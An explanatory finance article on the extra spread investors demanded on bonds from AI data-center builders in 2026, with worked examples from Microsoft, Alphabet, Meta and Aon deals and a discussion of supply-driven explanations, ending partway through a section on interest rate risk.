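# The extra yield investors demanded on AI companies' bonds in September 2026

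## How companies borrow in the bond market and how AI builders came to it

The AI premium is the extra yield investors demand on bonds from companies building AI data centers, compared with other companies' bonds of the same credit rating and maturity. It drew wide attention in September 2026, when buyers of highly rated US corporate bonds were demanding higher yields from Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and similar borrowers but were still eager to lend to insurers, banks and manufacturers. John Queen, who manages bond portfolios at Capital Group, called this split "a tale of two markets" in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

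The five central companies are Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they build and run the largest networks of data centers for cloud computing and AI. For most of the past decade, they paid for these data centers out of profits. In the autumn of 2025, they began to borrow on a scale rare in the corporate bond market.

A corporate bond is a loan that a company takes from many investors. The company promises to pay a fixed rate of interest, the coupon, and to repay the principal on a set date, the maturity. Investors can sell the bond to one another before that date, so its price moves every day. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity, so it rises when the price falls.

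The yield on a company's bond has two parts. The first is the yield on a US government bond, or Treasury, of similar maturity, which investors treat as nearly free of default risk. The second is the spread, which is the rest of the bond's yield. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and write "T+95" for a bond that yields 95 basis points more than the Treasury. The AI premium is a difference between spreads, so a rise in Treasury yields alone does not change it.

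### One bond from announcement to trading

Microsoft's bond sale of October 29, 2026 is a good example because its terms are public at almost every step. The day before, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company would seek additional funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so" (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*, Reuters). Microsoft then filed notice of the sale with the regulator, and Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and UBS began offering up to ten separate bonds, with maturities from two to 40 years.

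The company had a credit rating, a grade for how likely it is to repay. Moody's and S&P Global, the two largest rating agencies, grade borrowers on a scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB. Ratings of BBB- or higher are called investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or "junk". Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only American companies rated AAA by both agencies.

Next the banks gave price guidance, an opening offer of a spread. For the 40-year bond they started at up to 135 basis points over Treasuries. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, citing Bloomberg in *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), described that as similar to the spreads on comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, whose ratings are lower. Banks deliberately start with a generous spread to attract orders, then trim it until buyers start to drop out.

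The list of orders is called the order book. Microsoft's reached $115 billion for $25 billion of bonds, and the banks cut the spread on the 40-year bond to 105 basis points, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026). Order books can overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for tend to ask for more, but they are still useful for comparing deals. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds on July 7, orders came to 2.5 times the bonds on offer, down from 3.2 times in March, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had to add 18 to 21 basis points of yield on its longest bonds.

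The banks set the final terms at the end of the day. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) gives the main ones: 5.20% on the five-year bond (T+45), 5.55% on the 10-year (T+65) and 6.25% on the 30-year (T+95). Microsoft's previous 10-year bond, sold in January 2017, had a coupon of 3.3% (T+85). Higher Treasury yields account for the whole increase of more than two percentage points in the company's 10-year rate, since its spread shrank by 20 basis points between the two sales.

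A borrower usually has to pay a little more on a new bond than its existing bonds yield, to persuade investors to buy a large amount at once. This extra yield is called the new-issue concession. Microsoft's new bond due in 2056 paid T+95, while its old bond due in 2057 traded that week at T+74, which suggests a concession of about 21 basis points. This estimate is rough because the old bond has a 4.5% coupon and sells well below face value, so the two are not perfect substitutes. The old bond's spread had also widened by about 15 basis points since the start of October, and the new bond paid about 36 basis points more than the old bond's spread at that time.

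Trading began on October 30. Weak updates from Amazon and Intel had unsettled investors that morning. The spreads on Microsoft's five-, 10- and 30-year bonds each widened by 2 to 3 basis points, leaving the first buyers with a small loss.

### What a wider spread costs the holder

The size of the loss depends on the bond's duration, a measure of how sensitive its price is to its yield. A bond with a duration of 14, typically one with about 30 years to run, falls in price by about 14% for each percentage point that its yield rises. If its spread widens by 20 basis points (0.20 percentage points) while Treasury yields don't change, its price falls by about 2.8% (14 × 0.20%). An investor with $10 million of the bond would lose about $280,000.

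A 2.8% loss is large for this kind of asset. Microsoft's 30-year bond yields 95 basis points more than a Treasury, so the loss wipes out almost three years of that extra yield. The same 20 basis points on a five-year bond, with a duration of a little over 4, would cost less than 1%. An investor who holds to maturity is still repaid in full if the company doesn't default, but a bond fund has to value its holdings at market prices every day, so it records the loss right away.

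The hyperscalers have relied heavily on long-term bonds, whose prices are more sensitive to changes in yield. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) reports that 41% of their borrowing in 2025 and 2026 was at maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for a broad index of US corporate bonds. Alphabet sold a £1 billion bond that matures in 100 years.

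Investors who worry about default, or want to bet on it, can also use a credit default swap (CDS). The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. In late October 2026, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by InternetUA, protection cost 116 basis points a year on Meta and about 275 on Oracle. An investor insuring $10 million of debt therefore paid $116,000 a year for Meta and about $275,000 for Oracle.

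### Who buys, and the rules they buy under

Life insurers and pension funds are large buyers of long-term corporate bonds because they owe money decades from now, and a 30-year bond repays them at about the right time. Asset managers, who run bond funds for other investors, are the other large group. All of them also buy long-term Treasuries, so an Amazon bond competes with government bonds for the same money.

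Few of these buyers can choose bonds on their own judgment alone. US insurance regulators make insurers hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, and many funds promise their clients to buy only investment-grade bonds. A company can therefore lose many of its lenders when its rating falls below BBB-, even if its prospects have barely changed.

An index fund copies a published list of bonds, such as the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index, in which each company's weight depends on how much debt it has outstanding. The more a company borrows, the more of its debt the fund has to own. Managers who pick their own bonds are under similar but weaker pressure, because clients judge them against the index. TwentyFour Asset Management puts the hyperscalers at around 4.5% of the ICE BofA US Corporate Index, up from a very small share. Baynes (2026) adds in *Economics and markets*, a commentary for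 the fund manager Vanguard, that the long maturities of the hyperscalers' bonds raise the duration of the index, so people who own a plain bond fund take on more interest rate risk without having decided to.

Concentration limits, which cap how much a portfolio may hold of one company or sector, work against that pull. Matt Brill, who heads North American investment grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, told the trade publication *Chief Investment Officer* that they were one reason for buyers to hold back, and described the amount of AI debt as "too much of a good thing". A manager can consider Alphabet safe and still be unable to buy more of its bonds. Portfolios reach these limits sooner in smaller markets. After one Canadian-dollar deal each, Alphabet and Amazon made up about 3% of all investment grade corporate debt in that currency, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond Voyage* (2026).

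### How cash-rich companies became borrowers

Large technology companies sold bonds before the AI boom, often to buy other companies. Microsoft raised $19.75 billion in August 2016 and $17 billion in January 2017 around its purchase of LinkedIn, then did not borrow in the bond market again for more than nine years. These companies paid for day-to-day investment out of operating cash flow.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment. The five companies' capex rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and they planned to spend far more in 2026, according to Vanguard figures reprinted in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

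AI builders turned to the bond market over about three months in late 2025. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September, Meta sold $30 billion in October, and Alphabet sold $17.5 billion and Amazon $15 billion in November (Quartz, 2026). The November sale was Amazon's first in three years, according to Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree* (2026). Alphabet sold another $20 billion in February 2026. Amazon raised $37 billion on March 10 and sold another €14.5 billion of bonds in Europe the same week.

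Baynes gives the standard corporate finance explanation for why companies with so much cash coming in would borrow. Long bonds spread the cost of a data center over the years in which it should earn money, they leave the company with cash in hand, and for a highly rated borrower they cost less than selling shares. He adds that railroads, electrification and telecommunications were also funded largely by debt. His explanation treats the borrowing as a choice, which was a fair description in 2025.

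Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. By the autumn of 2026, Microsoft was the only large AI builder that still expected its free cash flow to stay positive, in its case through June 2027. Azhar reports that Alphabet's was negative by $9.07 billion in the third quarter, just after Meta posted its first negative figure in more than a decade.

After Alphabet's $25 billion sale in early August, none of the five hyperscalers sold another bond in the US market until Microsoft did at the end of October. Evidence of their borrowing costs in September therefore has to come from trading in their older bonds, CDS prices and deals by other AI borrowers.

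### How much they have borrowed

Vanguard counts about $35 billion of bonds a year from the five companies in 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Bank of America's total for 2025 is higher, at about $121 billion, and Gillum's *AI's New Frontier* uses the same figure. Both counts are supposed to cover the same five companies' bonds in the US market.

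The gap most likely comes from Meta's Hyperion data center. A separate legal entity borrowed roughly $27 billion in October 2025 to build it, and adding that to Vanguard's total gives about $120 billion. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and the methods must also differ in some other way, because Gillum's yearly average of $28 billion for 2020 to 2024 is lower than Vanguard's.

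*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), a Fortune article, has the best breakdown by company for 2026. Brill's firm, Invesco, may own some of the debt he writes about, but his amounts agree with other counts. The table adds Microsoft's October sale, which he leaves out.

| Company | Dollar bonds in 2026 | Foreign-currency bonds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion |
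| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | none listed |
| Oracle | $25 billion | none listed |
| Microsoft | $25 billion | none listed |

The dollar column adds up to $183 billion, close to the $182.0 billion that PitchBook, the research firm where Atkins writes, counted at the end of October. Vanguard's $132 billion is consistent with these totals, because adding Alphabet's August sale and Microsoft's October sale, at $25 billion each, brings it to $182 billion.

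Other published totals differ because they include different kinds of borrowing. Reuters reported that four of the companies had borrowed $194 billion by July 7 (Murugaboopathy, 2026), when Vanguard's count of dollar borrowing was still $132 billion. The gap comes from borrowing in foreign currencies. Aviva Investors put borrowing in all currencies at roughly $170 billion on June 26, and Amazon's July sale brings that to $195 billion.

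MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) counts more than $200 billion in dollar bonds alone by early July, because it adds SpaceX, Nvidia and Salesforce, which had sold $25 billion each. BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026) reports that Salesforce's money went largely to buying back its own shares, so its bond sale is weak evidence of borrowing for data centers. Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026) gives the largest figure in circulation, an estimate of nearly $500 billion for all AI-related debt.

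### Whether Microsoft borrowed in 2026

Two accounts of Microsoft's borrowing conflict, and both were wrong when published. On October 6, *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, named Microsoft among the companies raising debt "hand over fist". Brill wrote on November 30 that every major hyperscaler except Microsoft had issued debt during the year.

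Microsoft's filings show that it borrowed in the bond market once in 2026, three weeks after AFP's story and a month before Brill's. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 30, attributes the change in financing cash flows to smaller debt repayments, larger share buybacks and higher dividends, and mentions no new bond. Microsoft owed $46.1 billion of long-term debt on June 30. The filing of October 29 confirmed the bond sale.

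AFP's claim is defensible if "debt" includes leases. Microsoft had committed to $443.5 billion of future lease payments, many of them for data centers, and a lease, much like a bond, is a promise to pay. But Microsoft's new borrowing in the September bond market was zero.

### The market they borrow in

American companies had $11.5 trillion of bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, according to *US Corporate Bonds Statistics* (2026) from SIFMA, the trade association of the US securities industry. They sold $1.9 trillion of bonds from January to August 2026, a total they didn't reach in 2025 until the end of October. Brill, citing SIFMA, reports that sales rose 29.8% from the same months of 2025, while SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) gives "more than 26%". Later revisions to the data may explain the difference.

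The five hyperscalers sold about $157 billion of dollar bonds in those eight months, roughly 8% of SIFMA's total. That total includes junk bonds, which insurers and many funds cannot easily buy. Vanguard puts the five companies' share of new investment-grade bonds at 2% in 2024, 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026.

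## How large the premium was in September 2026

In September 2026, bonds from AI-related companies traded at a spread of about 115 basis points over Treasuries, compared with an average of 78 for the whole investment-grade market. *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a September 22 article by Gertrude Chavez-Dreyfuss of Reuters, published by KSL, cites Goldman Sachs for the first figure and ICE BofA for the second. The difference of about 37 basis points is the simplest estimate of the AI premium.

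The fund managers she interviewed saw the same split in new deals. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said recent takeover financings in pharmaceuticals and insurance had needed little or no concession because buyers wanted something other than hyperscaler debt. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said some hyperscaler deals had drawn fewer orders than such prominent borrowers usually get, and a number of deals had traded poorly after the sale. The managers said they were not worried about defaults.

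### Why 37 basis points is a rough measure

The two averages used to calculate the 37-point premium cover bonds with different ratings and maturities, and they come from different firms that track different lists of companies. Some of these differences make the premium look too big, and others make it look too small.

The ICE BofA index includes the hyperscalers' own bonds, at a weight of about 4.5%, so comparing them with the index slightly understates the premium. If the hyperscalers' bonds traded at 115 basis points, the rest of the index averaged about 76, and the gap was 39.

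Maturity matters more, because investors want a wider spread on longer bonds, and the share of debt running beyond 15 years is 25 percentage points higher for the hyperscalers than for the broad market. In its October sale, for example, Microsoft paid 95 basis points over Treasuries on its 30-year bonds and an average of 55 on its five- and 10-year bonds. That 40-point difference, applied to an extra 25% of the debt, adds about 10 basis points to the average spread. By this rough estimate, the hyperscalers' preference for long bonds could account for a quarter of the gap.

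A comparison with equally rated borrowers, by contrast, should show a larger premium. Most investment-grade bonds are rated A or BBB, while Microsoft is rated AAA and Alphabet and Meta are in the double-A range. Companies with ratings that high would normally pay less than the market average. But Oracle has a much lower rating and much wider spreads than the other four, so it raises any average that includes it.

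Correcting for overlap and maturity lowers the figure from 37 points to about 29. Correcting for ratings as well would probably raise it, by an amount that depends on how Goldman weights the companies in its group.

### Comparing bonds like for like

A cleaner estimate compares the yield on a single AI company's bond with same-day yields on bonds from companies outside AI that have the same rating and mature at about the same time. The premium is the AI company's yield minus the other company's. Exact matches are rare, so analysts usually draw a curve through the spreads of many similar borrowers and measure how far above it the AI company's bond sits.

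Alphabet's five-year bond from August pays a 4.875% coupon, according to *4,875% Kupon* (2026), a notice for German retail investors. Microsoft's five-year bond from October pays 5.20%, although Microsoft has the higher rating. Treasury yields had risen in the meantime, so the two coupons are weak evidence of how investors ranked the companies.

Lon Erickson, a portfolio manager at Thornburg Investment Management, told Reuters that bonds from Meta and Alphabet had consistently traded at wider spreads than those of similarly rated companies. He did not say how much wider. No hyperscaler sold bonds in September, so the best evidence comes from deals shortly before and after.

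On November 3, Meta announced a $15 billion sale that included a five-year bond at 5.85% and another due in 2033 at 6.25%, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale to fund AI* (2026). (The sale brought Meta's dollar bonds for the year to $40 billion, $15 billion more than in Brill's list.) Microsoft's terms from five days earlier imply a five-year Treasury yield of about 4.75%. If Treasury yields had barely moved since, Meta paid a spread of around 110 basis points on the five-year bond. The same method gives roughly 145 basis points for the bond due in 2033.

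Meta's five-year spread of 110 basis points was about 32 points above the market average of 78. It should have been below average, because Moody's rates Meta Aa3, which is better than most of the index, and five years is shorter than the index's average maturity.

The estimate may be too high because the market average dates from six weeks earlier, and corporate spreads may have widened since. If spreads across the market widened in October by as much as the spread on Microsoft's old long bond, about 15 basis points, Meta's excess over the average shrinks to 17 basis points. Meta had also just expanded a plan to sell up to $97.5 billion of shares, which may have unsettled bond buyers. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to attribute the premium to long maturities.

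When Meta sold $25 billion of bonds in April 2026, nearly all of the six portions carried wider spreads than in its October 2025 sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Peak orders fell from around $125 billion for $30 billion of bonds to $96 billion for $25 billion, so spreads widened even though demand fell only slightly relative to the size of the sale.

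*Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*, an article on the trade site FI Desk, gives a larger figure, reporting that the weighted average spread on Meta's bonds widened by 44.6 basis points in a year. Meta's outstanding bonds grew by $55 billion over the same year, the total of its October and April sales. If the new bonds had longer maturities than the old ones, they would have raised the average even if no existing bond had changed in price, so the figure probably overstates how much spreads widened on comparable Meta bonds.

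### Alphabet in August and Aon in September

Reuters illustrated the split with two bond sales. Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds on August 6 to help pay for its AI buildout, and needed a large concession to complete the deal, according to a research note from the bank BNY. Aon, an insurance broker, sold $13.5 billion on September 14 to help buy a competitor, USI Insurance Services, and its banks cut the spread on the 30-year portion by 35 basis points.

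The details of Alphabet's bond sale come from *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026), and the details of Aon's come from *Aon Raises $13.5 Billion From Bond Sale to Fund USI Takeover* (Smith and Gambale, 2026). Aon's ratings are in *Aon to acquire USI for $17.0B cash* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing.

| | Alphabet | Aon |
|---|---|---|
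| Date of sale | August 6 | September 14 |
| Amount | $25 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Rating | double-A range | Baa2 (Moody's), A- (S&P) |
| Peak orders | about $115 billion | up to $65 billion |
| Orders per dollar sold | $4.60 | $4.80 |
| Longest bond | 40 years | 30 years |
| Opening spread on it | 155 basis points | 150 basis points |
| Final spread on it | 130 basis points | 115 basis points |

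Relative to the amount on sale, Alphabet's bonds drew almost as many orders as Aon's, and in dollars they drew far more. Both sales beat the year's usual ratio of orders to bonds on sale, which was about four. The orders alone give little sign that investors were avoiding Alphabet.

While the banks were still taking orders, Alphabet's new bonds offered spreads up to 40 basis points wider than those on its existing bonds, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026). If the 40 basis points applied to the longest bond at its opening spread, the later cut of 25 left a premium of about 15 over existing bonds. This is in the same range as the roughly 21 that Microsoft paid in October and the 18 to 21 that Amazon added in July. It looks large mainly because takeover borrowers such as Aon were paying so little.

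Alphabet also paid a higher spread than Aon, partly because its bond was longer. Microsoft paid 10 basis points more for 40 years than for 30. Subtracting the same amount from Alphabet's 130 basis points gives about 120 for a 30-year bond, which is still about five more than Aon paid, even though Aon's ratings are several notches lower.

Aon looked like the riskier borrower in almost every respect. The rating agency Fitch put Aon's debt on watch for a downgrade on the day of the sale and expected the company to owe roughly four times its annual earnings until the end of 2027. Market conditions were also poor that Monday. The leaders of the largest AI companies had just called for slower development of the technology, oil prices were surging, and borrowing costs rose during the day.

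Aon's 30-year bond is also a fair comparison for Alphabet's. Aon must buy back the other six portions at 101 cents on the dollar if the takeover fails, which gives their buyers some protection. The 30-year bond has no such clause, so that protection doesn't explain its low spread.

Alphabet's premium is the five-point gap above plus the discount a double-A company would normally get relative to Aon. For long bonds that discount is typically some tens of basis points, so the premium is of the same order as the 37 points from the index comparison. Two deals five weeks apart are too little evidence for an exact figure.

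Alphabet's bonds seem to have held most of their value after they were sold. In late October, the opening guidance on Microsoft's 40-year bond, up to 135 basis points, was close to where comparable Alphabet bonds traded. That suggests the spread on Alphabet's longest bond had widened by only about five basis points since its sale, so the first buyers would have lost less than 1% from the change in spread. They lost more from the rise in Treasury yields over the same months.

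### Double-A bonds at triple-B prices

Two large investors described this kind of pricing in general terms. Russell Brownback, a senior bond manager at BlackRock, told Reuters that in some deals double-A companies had borrowed at close to triple-B spreads. John Queen of Capital Group said in the publication Chief Investment Officer that he had seen debt from "hyperscaler-type companies" rated AA or A trade at BBB levels, or even at BB, which is junk.

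Neither Brownback nor Queen named the bonds. Alphabet's sale fits Brownback's remark well, because Alphabet paid about as much as Aon, which Moody's rates in the triple-B range. The sale does not fit Queen's stronger claim, which is easier to match with bonds from separate entities that each own a single data center.

Remarks like these are only meaningful if the bonds have similar maturities. Microsoft has the highest possible rating, yet it paid a spread of 95 basis points on 30-year bonds when the average for the whole market had recently been 78. Longer bonds carry wider spreads, so this doesn't mean investors saw Microsoft as an average credit. For the same reason, a long double-A bond can look like triple-B debt when compared with an index of shorter bonds. The Alphabet and Aon comparison avoids most of this problem.

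### The bond behind Meta's "more than 7%"

On October 6, AFP reported in The Straits Times that "even Meta" had had to offer more than 7% a year. AFP did not name the bond, but it was almost certainly the one that financed Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, in late July. Press reports at the time, such as Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026), also described investors demanding yields above 7% on that bond.

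Sopaipilla Investor, rather than Meta, issued the $12.55 billion bond, which has a final maturity of 2048. Sopaipilla is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that borrows to own one project. Funds run by BlackRock own 80% of the El Paso venture and Meta owns the other 20%. Meta will rent the data center, and the SPV depends on that rent to repay its bondholders.

The yield was about 7.5%, according to 李's *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. 李 puts the spread over the 10-year Treasury at about 275 basis points, while 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026) puts it at 287.5. The banks' opening guidance was also 287.5 basis points, according to 金融界's *贝莱德发售123亿美元高评级债券 用于Meta得州数据中心* (2026), and several accounts agree that the spread did not tighten from there.

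If the spread was 287.5 basis points, it made up about 2.9 percentage points of the 7.5% yield. The remainder, about 4.6 points or more than three-fifths of the yield, was the rate the US government would have paid to borrow for 10 years.

Comparing the bond with a 10-year Treasury slightly overstates the premium, because the bond runs for 22 years and a Treasury that long yields more. Microsoft's terms in October imply that 30-year Treasuries yield about 40 basis points more than 10-year ones. But the SPV repays its principal in installments, which shortens the loan's average life, so the right correction is probably smaller.

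The bonds for Meta's previous project of this kind, the Hyperion data center in Louisiana, yielded 6.58% in October 2025, which Fortune (2025) called closer to junk territory despite an A+ rating from S&P. The El Paso bonds yielded about 92 basis points more. A wider spread over Treasuries accounted for roughly 40 of those, according to 中财网's *贝莱德123亿Meta数据中心债券获资金追捧* (2026), which leaves about 50, or about half the increase, for the rise in Treasury yields.

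Even the spread is a poor guide to what Meta pays to borrow in its own name. S&P rated the El Paso bond A+, one notch below Meta, because investors have no direct claim on the building. 赵 reports in *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, citing the *Financial Times*, that Meta can also end the lease without penalty if a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months. Fitch and a smaller agency, KBRA, gave the bond the same AA- rating as Meta. Its spread was more than twice the 130 basis points that Alphabet paid on 40-year debt less than two weeks later. A one-notch difference in rating cannot explain a gap that large, so buyers were probably charging for the unusual structure as well as for exposure to AI.

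Demand was weak, with orders of $20 billion, or 1.6 times the bonds on offer. The buyers got a good price, since the spread narrowed to about 260 basis points in early trading. If the SPV had sold the bonds at that spread, it would have saved about $34 million in interest in the first year.

### What the premium costs a borrower

A premium of 37 basis points on a $25 billion bond sale costs the company $92.5 million a year ($25 billion × 0.37%), or $925 million if the bonds are outstanding for 10 years.

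The $92.5 million premium is a lot of money, but it is small compared with total interest and capital spending. At Microsoft's 10-year rate of 5.55%, interest on $25 billion is nearly $1.4 billion a year, and the premium would be less than 7% of that. Alphabet plans capital expenditure of up to $205 billion in 2026, according to Dina, and the premium would be less than 0.05% of that.

If the five hyperscalers paid the premium on everything they borrowed in dollars from January to early November, about $198 billion, it would cost them some $730 million a year. The true cost is lower because companies pay the premium only on debt they sell after spreads widen, and the hyperscalers sold some of those bonds early in the year at narrower spreads. Investors who already own the companies' bonds lose money through lower prices when spreads widen. An increase of 37 basis points takes about 5% off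 the value of a typical 30-year bond.

### After September

The figures of 115 and 78 from September 22 are the latest published comparison of the two spreads. Later evidence from individual bonds suggests that the premium persisted. The spread on Microsoft's old long-term bond widened in October, Alphabet's longest bonds appear to have traded at slightly wider spreads than at their sale, and Meta's five-year bond in November paid more than the September market average.

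Meta also borrowed in euros for the first time in early November. It raised €9 billion at rates from 4.3% to 6.4%, with the last bonds due in 2065 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*). Investors placed a record €53 billion of orders, almost six times the amount on sale and a higher multiple than Alphabet or Aon achieved. They still charged Meta 1.4 times what Alphabet had paid to borrow in euros, as Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*. This difference shows that investors were no longer treating the strongest AI borrowers alike, though it is not itself an AI premium, because both companies are building AI data centers.

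## The view that buyers simply have too many AI bonds

Most of the bond buyers who demanded the extra yield blamed it on supply. They thought Alphabet, Meta and the other AI builders were still very likely to repay, but were selling bonds faster than investors could absorb them. In a Reuters article published by KSL, Russell Brownback of BlackRock attributed the wider spreads to straightforward supply and demand. Lon Erickson of Thornburg said, "Investors are only able to digest so much, so fast."

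Other fund managers agreed. CTV News quotes Neil Sutherland, head of US fixed income at Schroders, on the "indigestion" in technology spreads, and reports that large buyers were still comfortable with the credit of Amazon and Alphabet. After Amazon's July sale took the company's borrowing to $107 billion in 12 months, TwentyFour Asset Management's *Can the bond market digest AI hyperscaler supply?* described the sale as a test of how much the market could absorb rather than of credit quality. Vontobel's *AI* attributes most of the widening to the supply investors expect.

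The supply explanation has to rest on something particular to a few huge borrowers, rather than on the total amount of corporate bonds. In February, Payden & Rygel's *IG issuance as a share of US nonfinancial corporate debt* (2026) put the $1.8 trillion of investment-grade bonds forecast for the year at 12% of all corporate debt outstanding, about the same as in 2012 to 2017. Sales were heavy after that, and Ehsan (2026), in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, reported in late October that they had passed the record set during the pandemic. Even so, ordinary companies were still borrowing at very narrow spreads.

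### Limits on a single company

A $10 billion fund that can invest at most 3% of its assets in any one company can hold $300 million of Meta's debt. Suppose it owns $220 million of Meta's bonds and $90 million of debt from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that financed a Meta data center. The fund's risk managers count both as Meta debt, because Meta's rent repays the SPV's debt. The total is $310 million, so the fund is over its limit and can't buy Meta's next bond at any spread.

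Loren Moran of Wellington told Reuters that some institutions were nearing their limits on a single company's debt when they counted the debt of its data center vehicles. Existing holders would normally buy more of a bond if its spread widened enough. Once they reach their limits, the company has to find investors who own less of its debt, and some of those investors have stayed away because they want a higher yield.

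It is unclear how many funds are in this position. On average, each of the five hyperscalers makes up only about 1% of the main dollar index, so a fund that copies the index is well below a 3% limit. Such limits matter for managers who hold much more of a company's debt than the index does, funds with stricter rules, and funds that own a lot of debt outside the index. J.P. Morgan Asset Management points out that the main index leaves out many data center bonds because issuers sell them only to institutions and never register them for public sale. An investor's exposure to Meta can therefore be well above Meta's weight in the index.

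These limits also help explain where the companies borrow. Hyperscalers have sold bonds of 25 years or more in euros and Swiss francs, although companies rarely borrow for so long in those currencies. The bond manager PIMCO thinks they did so largely to reach investors who measure their performance against other indexes and have more room for these companies' bonds.

### Sales that come as a surprise

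Nick Elfner of Breckinridge said investors can plan for a large borrowing program if the company tells them what to expect. He said a company does damage when it sells more bonds without warning a few months after its last sale, often at a wider spread.

Suppose an investor buys a 10-year bond that yields 100 basis points more than Treasuries, and three months later the company sells a nearly identical bond at 120. Nobody will pay the old price for the first bond, so its spread also rises to about 120 and its price falls by about 1.5%. The investor will want a higher yield next time, to cover the risk of another such loss.

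J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that the first surprise hyperscaler deal in the second half of 2026 drew orders for only 1.4 times as many bonds as were on offer, down from an average of 3.5 to 4.5 times in the first half. The deal was most likely Amazon's in July, for which other reports put orders at 2.5 times. The lower figure may count only the orders that remained after the banks cut the spread, but demand fell by either measure.

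New AI bonds also traded badly. Spreads on about two-thirds of new investment-grade bonds normally narrow in the first few days, according to Bloomberg data cited by 李 in *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*. The spread on Amazon's 10-year bond instead widened by up to 7 basis points, and the spread on Nvidia's widened by about 5 in its first week. Those moves cost buyers roughly half a percent at most. But John Servidea, who helps run investment-grade finance at JPMorgan, said the biggest obstacle facing banks and borrowers was weak trading after the sale.

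The companies responded by telling buyers how long they would wait before selling more bonds. Oracle said in February that it did not expect to sell more in 2026. Meta said in April that it would wait until at least the fourth quarter, and its next sale was in November. Alphabet said its August sale would be its last in the US market that year. People familiar with Meta's April deal told Bloomberg that the assurance had helped steady demand. This supports the supply explanation, since a promise to wait six months does little to change whether Meta can repay a 30-year bond. Alphabet offered extra yield along with its promise, so it is unclear how much the promise itself helped demand.

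李 reports that banks had begun to leave the largest technology deals out of their weekly forecasts of new bonds, which made sales harder to predict. Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at DoubleLine, said that a bank preparing a $20 billion sale does not want to reveal it, because investors might cut their holdings in advance. In October, credit strategists said in *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) that AI borrowing was straining investors' portfolios because it would go on for years and companies gave so little notice of it.

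### Why it can pay to wait

Erickson said many investors would rather keep money available for hyperscaler bonds later, in case spreads widen further, than build large positions now. They give up little by waiting. At a premium of 37 basis points, a hyperscaler bond earns about 0.19% more over six months than an ordinary company's bond. On a 10-year bond, the premium has to widen by only 2.5 basis points to cancel that gain. An investor who expects it to widen by more than that does better to own the ordinary bond and switch later.

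Higher borrowing costs normally discourage some companies from borrowing, which slows the supply of new bonds. But John Queen of Capital Group told Chief Investment Officer that companies expecting returns of 30% to 50% on AI may not care about another 50 or 100 basis points of interest. If those companies don't cut back, he argued, spreads will have to widen until they attract enough buyers, and even bonds that look cheap now would be "a better deal down the road".

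But waiting can't push spreads up forever, because if enough investors hold out for a better price, the price falls right away and there is less to gain from holding out longer. By late October, at least one very large buyer thought the market had reached that point. Rick Rieder, who oversees global bond investing at BlackRock, had spent a weekend reviewing AI financings and taking part in some of them, according to 凤凰网's *贝莱德：AI债券机会胜过长期美债* (2026). He said that pricing on new bonds had improved and that a portfolio of short-dated, single-A debt could yield about 7%.

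BlackRock has a stake in these deals' success, so Rieder is not a neutral source. Still, his enthusiasm is consistent with a market that has too many bonds, where buyers return once prices fall far enough. Two months earlier, Kshitij Sinha of Canada Life Asset Management had said he was in no hurry to add to his holdings because of how much each company planned to spend.

### Long bonds use up room for interest rate risk

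Bond managers have limited money and a limited appetite for interest rate risk. A 30-year bond adds more than three times as much of that risk as a five-year bond of the same value. A manager who buys one and must keep the portfolio's duration close to the index's therefore has to offset it by selling other long bonds or buying short ones.

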